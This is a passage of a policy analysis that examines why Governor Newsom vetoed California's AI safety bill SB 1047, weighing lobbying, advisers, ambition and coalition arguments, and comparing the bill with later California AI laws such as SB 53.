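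Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, shared the stage with him that day. Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI* reported that Li criticised a bill that would regulate models by size, fearing it would hurt smaller developers and protect Big Tech. The report did not name the bill, but the description fits SB 1047. Li also called human extinction more science fiction than reality, and said disinformation, bias and privacy were "much more real problems". Chayes argued for open-source AI.

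Newsom therefore heard the objection to size thresholds in person ten weeks before Li published her article against the bill and more than three months before the Chamber asked for a veto. He also heard a Stanford computer scientist make the case for putting present harms first, a central argument of AI ethics groups.

Newsom said more on 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, where he was interviewed by Marc Benioff, the company's chief executive and godfather to Newsom's eldest child. He signed bills against election deepfakes on stage, which he admitted was a bit of a "stunt", according to a San Francisco Chronicle report republished by Government Technology as *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*. He called those bills "surgical" and contrasted them with SB 1047, which he feared could have a "chilling effect" on the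 open-source community. He doubted that many people had read SB 1047, though he said "a lot of people have feelings about it".

Newsom also asked which of AI's risks were "demonstrable" and which were "hypothetical", a distinction that Lofgren and Li had drawn too. His other worry was that signing the "wrong bills" over several years could do profound damage to the state's competitiveness. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that."

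Newsom still presented the decision as open. He recounted in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) that he had watched two leaders in the field argue backstage over whether he should sign. In an interview the same day, he said the outcome depended on "who the last person on the call was." Wiener told reporters that day that Newsom's general statements in support of both innovation and regulation aligned with the bill, according to a Los Angeles Times report republished by ArcaMax. Wiener's view was optimistic, since nearly everything Newsom had said about SB 1047 itself was a reason to veto it.

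### Matching the reasons with earlier arguments

Each of Newsom's reasons resembles something that other people had already said or written.

| Newsom's reason | Who had made a similar argument |
|---|---|
| Size and cost are a poor test of danger | Li in May; the California Chamber of Commerce in September |
| The law should consider how a system is used | Andrew Ng; the California Chamber's coalition in August and September |
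| The bill could create a false sense of security | The Transparency Coalition's founders, who feared that legislators would think they had dealt with AI |
| Rules should rest on better evidence | Lofgren; the eight members of Congress; the Software & Information Industry Association; Ion Stoica and the other signatories of the academics' open letter |
| Rules should adapt as AI changes | Mozilla |

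The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) came closest to Newsom's objection about use in its letter of 6 September, which opposed regulating "the development of technology itself, instead of the implementation and uses of it". Lofgren and Eshoo, both members of Congress, made a slightly different point. They asked for a targeted approach to "real-world harm", which concerns the harms a law should address more than whether it should regulate models or their uses. EFF came closer to Newsom's objection than they did with its example of phishing emails, which are dangerous only because of what the sender does with them. The laws that AI ethics groups usually seek also regulate particular uses, so Newsom's objection could have appealed to both business lobbyists and ethics groups.

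The members of Congress had described methods for reducing AI's risks as "still in their infancy", and Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy". Stoica's *Open Letter*, which was gathering signatures by mid-September, warned of a "chilling effect" on investment and small businesses, and Newsom used the same phrase at Dreamforce. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because both are stock phrases that he could have picked up anywhere.

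Newsom may also have influenced the lobbyists' arguments. The Chamber quoted his warning and told him that California had 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a figure his office had published in May. Lobbyists have good reason to repeat what a governor already believes, so a resemblance between their arguments and his may only show that they had studied him.

A governor can also leave out reasons that would look bad in writing. Newsom spoke to Benioff about competitiveness and the open-source community, but his veto message concentrated on protecting the public and mentioned innovation only in general terms. The reasons in the message may have been his main ones, or the ones he most wanted to defend. A staff memo, or an account from someone who saw him change his mind after a particular letter, could show who persuaded him, but neither has appeared in the reporting on the veto.

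### His advisers and the other AI bills

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Li, Chayes and Tino Cuéllar would help the state develop "workable guardrails". Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) quotes Li as saying that governing AI required "scientific evidence". Newsom made a similar point in his veto message. Of the three, only Li is known to have publicly opposed the bill.

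Teri Olle, whose group had co-sponsored the bill, found it "ironic" that Newsom would ask its outspoken critics to design safeguards. Li replied that it would be ironic to leave out "the experts who are building in AI". Newsom's administration had worked with her Stanford institute since 2023, so he already had reason to respect her. Her appointment shows that he wanted her advice after the veto, but not that she had persuaded him to veto the bill.

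Newsom's request for evidence led to a study. In December 2024 the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) expected to publish a final report by the following summer. When Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's AI safety bills, in September 2025, the California Governor's Office (2025) said the bill built on the report's recommendations. His demand for evidence was therefore more than an excuse, though he could also have had political reasons for the veto.

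Newsom also defended himself by pointing to the AI bills he had signed. His office counted 17 in the 30 days before the announcement, although its list contains 18. Seven dealt with sexual images or election material, and two with performers' digital replicas. The others covered subjects such as health care, education and training data. One of them, SB 896, which Newsom signed the day he vetoed SB 1047, directed the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. It dealt with some of the same dangers as SB 1047 but assigned the work to state officials instead of imposing SB 1047's duties on developers.

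Newsom did not sign every bill that regulated a particular use of AI. On 20 September he had already vetoed SB 892, which would have set standards for the automated decision systems that the state bought. The bill fitted his stated concern with "critical decision-making" well, but he objected that it would disrupt existing work and cost money that was not in the budget. These are ordinary reasons for a veto and do not show that his complaint about SB 1047 was insincere.

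### Reports of private lobbying

Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), by Jeremy White and Lara Korte, is the most detailed account of the politics and quotes most of its sources by name. Supporters of the bill made stronger claims. In Jacobin, Lovely attributed the veto to "a tech industry pressure campaign". Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blamed powerful donors, and an opinion article in The Guardian emphasised lobbyists close to Newsom. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported "intense lobbying" by technology companies, Hollywood actors, venture capital firms and politicians, but gave no source.

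| Reported influence | Who reported it | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Conway, an investor and Democratic donor | Transformer | Described as something he "reportedly" did |
| Jason Kinney, hired by Andreessen Horowitz | The American Prospect and Transformer | The hiring, with no account of what he told Newsom |
| Nancy Pelosi | White and Korte | Her public opposition and her closeness to Newsom |
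| Zoe Lofgren | White and Korte | Her letters, and unattributed reporting that she contacted legislators |
| Organised local opposition and tax revenue | Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor, quoted by White and Korte | Her own opinion |
| Fear of offending donors before a presidential run | Catie Stewart, a consultant, quoted by White and Korte | Her own opinion |

Nobody in the table is quoted describing a private conversation with Newsom about the bill. Stewart used to work for Wiener, so she knew Sacramento politics but had reason to sympathise with his side. Jim Wunderman of the Bay Area Council, which had asked for the veto, praised the decision but did not claim to have caused it. He told Politico that the bill "would have put the brakes on" Newsom's effort to promote AI.

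Hiring Kinney is the strongest evidence of an attempt to reach Newsom privately, because a company usually hires a governor's confidant to get a hearing. What happened at any meeting is unknown. The evidence about Pelosi is weaker still. She praised the veto on X less than an hour after the announcement, but she had publicly opposed the bill and could be expected to welcome its defeat. Conway, the investor Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan also thanked or praised Newsom afterwards.

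Donations gave some of these people a closer relationship with Newsom. The Los Angeles Times found that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall. Conway had supported Wiener too. The bill's supporters also included Newsom donors, such as J.J. Abrams, so there were donors on both sides. The donations help explain who could get Newsom's attention, but they do not show what anyone asked him to do.

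Both sides also campaigned publicly. Celebrities signed a letter supporting the bill, while Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song urging Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The artists' known appeals were mostly public. Actors had worked with Newsom's office on their own bills, but reporters did not describe a private meeting about SB 1047.

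Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, had better access than the outside observers but an obvious interest in defending him. He told Politico that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and that California could protect the public while fostering innovation. These remarks addressed the accusation that Newsom was too close to the industry but did not identify who had called him.

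Newsom's record supports the simpler explanation that he was already reluctant to restrict an industry he admired. He had been friends with some of its leaders since his years as mayor of San Francisco, and in a 2013 book he criticised governments for adopting technology too slowly. But he did not always side with the companies. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, despite opposition from Chamber of Progress and NetChoice.

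Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have required a human operator in heavy autonomous vehicles, and he vetoed another attempt in 2024. The Teamsters, a powerful union, backed both bills and argued for jobs and safe streets. Although the bills had this support and addressed a present problem, Newsom put the state's position in technology first, or at least refused to subordinate it. A larger coalition for SB 1047 might therefore have met the same reluctance, although the two subjects differ too much for one veto to predict the other.

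### Presidential ambitions

Stewart told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for someone considering a presidential run in the next four to eight years. Transformer and thezvi also thought ambition had influenced Newsom. The explanation is plausible, since he was in his final term as governor and a national campaign would need money. But Stewart was speaking generally about politicians in Newsom's position, and neither Transformer nor thezvi cited a conversation in which Newsom had linked the bill to his ambitions.

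Ambition could also have led him to sign the bill. Transformer's article argued that he might have made "a grave miscalculation" because voters strongly favoured regulating AI. A later NBC News report, *Gavin Newsom takes a populist turn on AI*, contrasted his earlier protection of technology companies' interests with a more critical approach ahead of a possible campaign in 2028. Since ambition could explain either decision, it does little to explain the veto without evidence of what Newsom thought in September 2024 would help him.

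### What he said about civil-rights and AI ethics groups

In his veto message, Newsom mentioned "ethicists" once, in a list of people he wanted to work with on future rules, but named no civil-rights, privacy or AI ethics organisation. Such groups' positions on SB 1047 are also absent from the veto announcement, reports of his remarks in May and September, and comments to reporters by Salladay and Newsom's economic adviser, Dee Dee Myers. He may have discussed them in another interview or in private.

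Newsom's veto message does not mention the ethics groups, but it also names no company, union or individual member of Congress, so the omission is weak evidence by itself. It does not show that he ignored the groups or that their silence reassured him.

Newsom had a chance to hear from one rights organisation, NOW. It sent him a letter, and then on 17 September, the day of his conversation with Benioff, it joined youth groups and doctors at an online press conference where Wiener's allies urged Newsom to sign the bill. In his reported comments, he did not answer NOW's concerns about women's safety.

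Newsom used language common among AI ethics groups. He listed misinformation, deepfakes, privacy and disruption to work among the risks that other bills addressed, and said his administration was guided by "accountability, fairness, and transparency". But he could have taken these ideas from Li, members of Congress or his own officials, who had been working on AI policy since his September 2023 executive order.

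In his known remarks, Newsom came closest to mentioning a split among people who cared about AI when he told the Los Angeles Times that the bill had "divided so many folks". He did not say whom he meant, and by then the bill had publicly divided computer scientists, technology companies and California Democrats.

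## Comparison with other California AI bills

Newsom's known remarks do not show whether stronger support from civil-rights, privacy and AI ethics groups would have changed his mind about SB 1047. His decisions on other technology bills offer an indirect test. Between 2023 and 2026, he signed some of these bills, including a second AI safety bill from Wiener, and vetoed others. The bills had very different purposes and supporters.

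### Who blames the missing groups

Few people, if any, seem to have argued that these groups' absence helped cause the veto. The campaigners, journalists and analysts who explained the veto soon afterwards mostly blamed the technology industry, Newsom's ambitions or the bill's drafting.

Of the three co-sponsors, only Economic Security California Action gave a reason for the veto, citing the industry's money and influence. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice regretted the veto and promised to keep campaigning, but did not explain it. Wiener complained that Newsom's office had not shared its criticisms "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". If he was right, nobody in the governor's office had told him which amendments or allies might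 persuade Newsom to sign.

In *Statement Veto of SB 1047*, the Future of Life Institute blamed the veto on "furious lobbying" by companies that wanted to follow their own rules. The institute also counted civil-society groups among the bill's supporters, so it is unlikely to have thought that a lack of their support decided the outcome. Lovely argued that the industry's main motive was to avoid liability for harm caused by its models.

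Astral Codex Ten blamed the veto on wealthy donors and investors close to Newsom, and on the AI safety movement's inexperience. It said the bill's opponents had spent decades building political influence, while the movement was young and had shown little interest in events such as the 2021 recall campaign, when Newsom needed help. This explanation is similar to the claim about missing allies, since older advocacy groups could have supplied some of that influence. However, the blog was describing a shortage of political favours, which an endorsement from a privacy group would not have fixed.

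Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, put more weight on drafting. They thought the bill attracted so much hostility partly because its first version included perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that might have had far-reaching effects on open-source AI. Like the bill's supporters, they noted that existing law already required reasonable care, and thought the amended bill would mostly have clarified how to meet that duty. They advised future campaigners to make that clear and to say how far they were prepared to restrict AI development, but did not advise recruiting more allies.

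After the veto, From the New World's newsletter *Need to Know* repeated the complaint by Democrats on the House science committee that the bill neglected present risks, but it did not attribute the argument to any ethics group.

Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should next join a "popular front" behind a bill that combined SB 1047 with rules addressing the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethics groups. His question implies that a broader coalition might succeed where the first had failed, though he did not say that the lack of one had caused the veto.

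Dean Ball, the critic who had helped write AIPI's September poll, responded in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. He warned safety advocates against an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation, which he feared would turn a broadly pro-technology movement against technology. He admitted that the strategy "could even work", but suggested that advocates instead break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency.

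thezvi came closer to disputing the claim, arguing that Newsom would have been more likely to veto a more comprehensive bill. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted in the same post, also thought he would have vetoed one. Both were responding to Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 left out smaller models, and neither was discussing coalitions. Their argument still matters here, because rights groups would probably have wanted extra provisions in return for their support.

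### What the claim assumes

For the groups' absence to have contributed to the veto, four things must be true:

1. The groups were absent from the campaign.
2. Wiener and the co-sponsors could have won their support at an acceptable price.
3. Newsom would have given that support some weight.
4. The added weight could have changed his decision.

The first is only partly true. ACLU California Action and several research institutes were missing from the committees' lists, but NOW, Consumer Watchdog and Accountable Tech supported the bill. In their veto-day statement, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also named Parents Together, a family advocacy group, as a supporter. They offered reporters an interview with Accountable Tech's communications director, so Accountable Tech was working closely with the campaign by then. Its policy director,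 Kaili Lambe, adopted the AI safety groups' argument. She told The Hill, in *The future of AI rules*, that the bill would have put safeguards on "some of the biggest and scariest unknown potential uses of AI".

Wiener had already gained one ally, Economic Security California Action, by adding the CalCompute provision to SB 1047. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group's national affiliate came up with CalCompute, and "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wishes with those of the safety groups. This account relies on anonymous sources and is vague about the details, but it is consistent with the bill's text, since CalCompute has little to do with preventing catastrophes.

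A similar deal with privacy or civil-rights groups would have been harder. EFF wanted to delete most of the bill, while the Transparency Coalition wanted to make it tougher. Wiener also seems to have bargained mainly with other groups. He told KQED that his amendments reflected advice from safety groups, academics, start-ups and developers such as Anthropic. His list included no civil-rights groups or unions, although he may have consulted some.

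Trust was also a problem. Astral Codex Ten suggested that some socialists had believed AI safety advocates were stooges who exaggerated the technology's dangers to advertise it, and that the fight over SB 1047 made this harder to believe. Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine Current Affairs, wrote that he had once dismissed most claims about AI's power to disrupt society as hype but had partly changed his mind after using it. Robinson doesn't speak for privacy groups, but if the blog is right about the left in general, these allies would have been easier to recruit after the veto than before it.

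The remaining assumptions concern Newsom. Outsiders thought his decision was still open in mid-September. Thezvi reports that the bill's chances on Polymarket, a betting site, fell from 46 to 20 per cent on 17 September, the day Newsom expressed worry about its "chilling effect". Bettors had no special access to the governor, and Ball thought they had been slow to see that a veto was coming. But if they were even roughly right, his decision could still be swayed that month, and his treatment of other bills helps show what might have swayed it.

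### Bills with union backing

Newsom vetoed the Teamsters' two bills on autonomous trucks, which are a useful test of the third assumption because the union clearly supported them. In his second veto message, he said he had offered several amendments without success, according to the Los Angeles Times. The union may therefore have been strong enough to get a negotiation, which Wiener said he never had, even though neither bill was signed.

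Newsom also disappointed journalists' unions in 2024. Legislators shelved a bill that would have made Google and Meta pay news outlets for their work and replaced it with a plan for Google and the state to spend $250 million over five years on AI research and local journalism. Newsom was a party to the deal. Publishers supported it, while the unions opposed it and had no part in the negotiations. Lorena Gonzalez of the California Labor Federation said Newsom was "enamored" with technology.

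SAG-AFTRA had more success. Newsom signed both of its bills on digital replicas, but neither prevented anyone from building an AI model. The truck bills, by contrast, would have removed much of the reason to use driverless trucks. Union support seems to have mattered more for bills that did not restrict the technology itself, and SB 1047 would have regulated it directly.

These cases suggest that Newsom did not simply defer to a large, well-organised group with a present-day complaint. Privacy and civil-rights groups have fewer members and less money than the Teamsters, so their endorsements alone probably would not have moved him. But they might have made it harder for opponents to argue that the bill ignored real harms.

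### What changed with SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in January 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. It was the first American law aimed mainly at catastrophic risk from AI. Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047 to address the same danger, and both went to Newsom, so SB 53 is the closest available comparison.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
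|---|---|---|
| Models and developers | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, among other harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
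| Safety protocol | Developers must write, publish and follow one | Developers must write, publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No such ban |
| Shutdown capability and yearly outside audits | Compulsory | Not compulsory |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or immediately if there is an imminent physical danger |
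| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, with damages and with penalties tied to computing costs | Attorney General enforces the duties on transparency and reporting |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute | A plan, if funded | A plan, if funded |
| Opponents listed by the Senate Judiciary Committee | Nine | None in time for the analysis |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

Two of Newsom's main objections to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models and that it ignored how people would use them, apply equally to SB 53. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, and its revenue test excludes even more developers, since a small company with a very large model would be exempt from most of the duties. Those duties also do not depend on how a model is used. Newsom may have changed his mind, or these objections may never have been decisive, as thezvi suspected of the one about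 model size.

SB 53 did more to meet Newsom's request for flexible rules based on evidence. It requires the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature on revising the law's scope as AI changes, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025). Newsom's office says the bill also built on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which he commissioned after the veto.

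The study drew on people from several sides of the 2024 dispute. Of the 22 reviewers who commented on the March 2025 draft, Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig had asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan had co-written the passage on phishing that EFF used against it. Most of the others were academics, many from UC Berkeley or Harvard, and none is listed as representing a civil-rights group, union or AI company. Such groups could have commented in other ways, but the formal review did not include the advocacy groups missing from SB 1047's lists.

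The other large change was that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement, its compulsory audits and its duty of reasonable care. Liability and the shutdown requirement had been among the industry's main complaints, so removing them probably reduced the opposition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis covers only one early stage, so companies could have objected later. At the same stage in 2024, however, nine groups had already opposed SB 1047.

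The final Senate votes on SB 53 and SB 1047 were almost identical, so legislators do not seem to have been much more enthusiastic about SB 53. A larger majority therefore doesn't explain why Newsom signed it.

The committee's summary does not list SB 53's supporters, so it is unclear from the summary whether they included rights groups. If they did not, Newsom was willing to sign a bill on catastrophic risk without those groups' support. If they did, the effect of that support on his decision cannot be separated from the effects of an expert report, lighter duties and less early opposition.

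### Two bills on present harm that Newsom vetoed

In the same year Newsom vetoed two bills about harm that AI already does, AB 1064 on children and SB 7 on workers. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarises both bills without listing their supporters. The vetoes are therefore better evidence of his attitude to the kind of law that child-safety groups, unions and AI ethics groups tend to want than of a particular coalition's influence.

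AB 1064 was about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. It would have stopped companies from offering one to anyone under 18 if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm, provide unsupervised therapy, engage in sexually explicit conversation or flatter the user excessively. Newsom called these interactions "abhorrent" and said he strongly supported the bill's goal. But he thought its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors, who he said needed to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

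Newsom wanted that bill to build on SB 243, a chatbot law he had signed that imposed lighter duties. SB 243 requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial and to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Newsom was therefore willing to regulate chatbots, but he chose to require disclosure and safety procedures rather than keep the product from children.

SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers about automated decision systems that affected them, and would have limited how employers used those systems. It fit Newsom's stated preference for regulating uses of AI, especially in "critical decision-making", better than SB 1047, which regulated models. But he vetoed SB 7 too, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". He had made a similar complaint about SB 1047's standards for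 "even the most basic functions".

This makes it less likely that Wiener could have saved SB 1047 by rewriting it as the kind of law AI ethics groups usually seek. Rules on discrimination or workplace decisions would have affected many more businesses than rules for the few developers of covered models, and Newsom was wary of broad rules in both cases.

These vetoes were exceptions. The committee lists 28 bills under artificial intelligence in 2025. Thirteen reached Newsom, who signed ten and vetoed three. The third veto was of SB 11, which would have required sellers of tools for making digital replicas to warn customers about unlawful use. He vetoed it because he doubted that a warning would deter wrongdoers.

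The ten bills Newsom signed included new remedies against "nudification" websites, which make fake nude images of real people, and AB 316, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it acted on its own. He was therefore willing to make it easier to hold people liable for AI, at least when a bill did not tell them how to build or release a model.

### AB 2930 and disagreement among ethics groups

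Unlike SB 1047, most bills about present harm never reached Governor Newsom. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 was the main California bill on discriminatory algorithms in 2024. It would have set transparency, accountability and fairness rules for automated systems that play a substantial part in decisions with serious consequences for people. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it died in the Senate.

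Bauer-Kahan chaired that committee, so the bill had an influential author. She had already carried a similar bill, AB 331, which died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee earlier in the two-year session. In 2025 she tried again with AB 1018, which covered automated decisions in areas such as employment, housing, healthcare and criminal justice. By the end of the year it was in the Senate's inactive file, where a bill waits without a vote.

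Groups with similar aims disagreed about AB 2930. Consumer Watchdog reported that privacy advocates criticised it, and EFF reportedly opposed it, even though it dealt with the kind of harm EFF had accused SB 1047's supporters of neglecting. Amendments reportedly narrowed the bill before it died. A group that wants strong rules on discrimination can reasonably oppose a weak bill, because it may fear that legislators will consider the problem solved after passing it. The Transparency Coalition's founders had the same fear about SB 1047.

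Wiener therefore had no single bloc of ethics groups to win over. Adopting AB 2930's rules to attract civil-rights groups might also have drawn that bill's critics into the fight over SB 1047, and it would have tied SB 1047 to an idea that could not pass the Legislature on its own.

Workers' bills had similar trouble in 2025. Besides the vetoed SB 7, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists three bills on workplace surveillance tools, AB 1221, AB 1331 and SB 238, none of which became law that year. One stopped in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, another went to the inactive file and the third was still in the privacy committee. SB 1047, which few rights groups supported, had gone further than any of these three.

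### The laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI audits, a subject SB 1047 also covered. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to designate independent organisations with the expertise to evaluate risks from AI systems. The agency must set the criteria by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess. The bill had stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee in 2025.

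OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic reportedly backed both laws. The laws are much easier for a developer to accept than SB 1047's audit rule, which would have required developers of covered models to hire an auditor every year. They mainly cover who can act as an auditor and how the state oversees auditors.

Together with SB 53, they follow Ball's advice more closely than Wiblin's suggestion. SB 1047 combined transparency, whistleblower protection, audits and liability. SB 53 took the first two, and SB 813 and AB 1405 took up audits. Legislators got parts of SB 1047 signed without putting every critic's concerns into one large bill. But the laws came one or two years later and were weaker, so they don't prove that the broader coalition would have failed.

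Labour and child-safety advocates also made progress in 2026. Newsom reportedly signed a ban on firing workers by AI alone, which is narrower than SB 7's rules on automated decisions at work. On 10 September he signed laws that require companies to assess the risks of new chatbots before launching them and allow fines of up to $1 million per child for companies that harm children. He had promised such a bill when he vetoed AB 1064.

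Newsom thus signed something on each of the three subjects (catastrophe, children and work) within two years of vetoing a more ambitious bill. He may have objected to the details and accepted better drafts. Public concern may also have grown, or he may have wanted a tougher record before a possible presidential campaign, as NBC News suggested. Any of these explanations could be true without a change in which groups supported SB 1047.

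### Why the cases cannot isolate one cause

The table lists the bills most relevant to the claim. "None listed" means only that the committee's summaries do not name supporters or opponents.

| Bill | Known backers and industry stance | Main duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous truck bills, 2023 and 2024 | Teamsters in favour | Human operator in heavy vehicles | Both vetoed |
| AB 2602 and AB 1836, 2024 | SAG-AFTRA in favour | Limits on digital replicas of performers | Both signed |
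| AB 2930, 2024 | Some privacy advocates critical | Transparency and fairness in automated decisions | Died in the Senate |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety groups, unions, artists and NOW in favour; most of the technology industry opposed | Prevention of catastrophic harm, with liability | Vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | No timely opposition at the Senate Judiciary Committee | Published safety protocols and incident reports | Signed |
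| SB 243, 2025 | None listed | Disclosure and suicide protocols for companion chatbots | Signed |
| AB 1064, 2025 | None listed | No risky companion chatbots for minors | Vetoed |
| SB 7, 2025 | None listed | Notice and limits for automated decisions about workers | Vetoed |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly in favour | State oversight and registration of AI auditors | Both signed |
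| Firing law, 2026 | None listed | No firing decisions by AI alone | Reportedly signed |

Comparing these bills can't measure the effect of rights groups' support, because no two are alike in everything else. SB 1047 and SB 53 are closest in subject, but they differ in duties, liability, early opposition and the role of the expert report, and Newsom faced different political circumstances in 2025.

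The table also has too few bills to establish which features decided their outcomes. Suppose each bill had only five relevant features, each either present or absent: support from rights groups, industry opposition, new liability, a focus on the largest developers and an expert report. These could combine in 32 ways, but the table has only 13 bills, and several share the same combination, so most combinations never occur. Industry opposition, the strictness of the duties or a mixture of the two could each explain every outcome.

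The cases are also not independent of each other. Wiener wrote SB 53 knowing why Newsom had rejected SB 1047, and Newsom commissioned the study that helped shape SB 53. Signing one bill can also make it easier to veto another. In 2024 Newsom defended his veto of SB 1047 by pointing to other AI bills he had signed, and in 2025 he defended his veto of AB 1064 by pointing to SB 243, which he had signed.

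A comparison limited to bills that reached the governor also leaves out many of the weakest, which the Legislature had already rejected. Rights groups may have most of their influence in the Legislature, where they can persuade members to stop a bill or keep it alive, and Newsom's signatures and vetoes would not reveal that influence. On SB 1047, the missing groups could have persuaded some of the Assembly Democrats who did not vote for it. A larger majority would have made an override more credible, although nobody knows whether those Democrats would have listened.

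Among bills on present harms, the two chatbot bills of 2025 come closest to a fair comparison, because Newsom decided on both in the same year and they addressed much the same danger. He signed the bill that required warnings and procedures, and vetoed AB 1064, which might have kept minors from using the product. He said AB 1064's restrictions were too broad, but companies may also have fought it harder because it threatened them with the loss of young customers.
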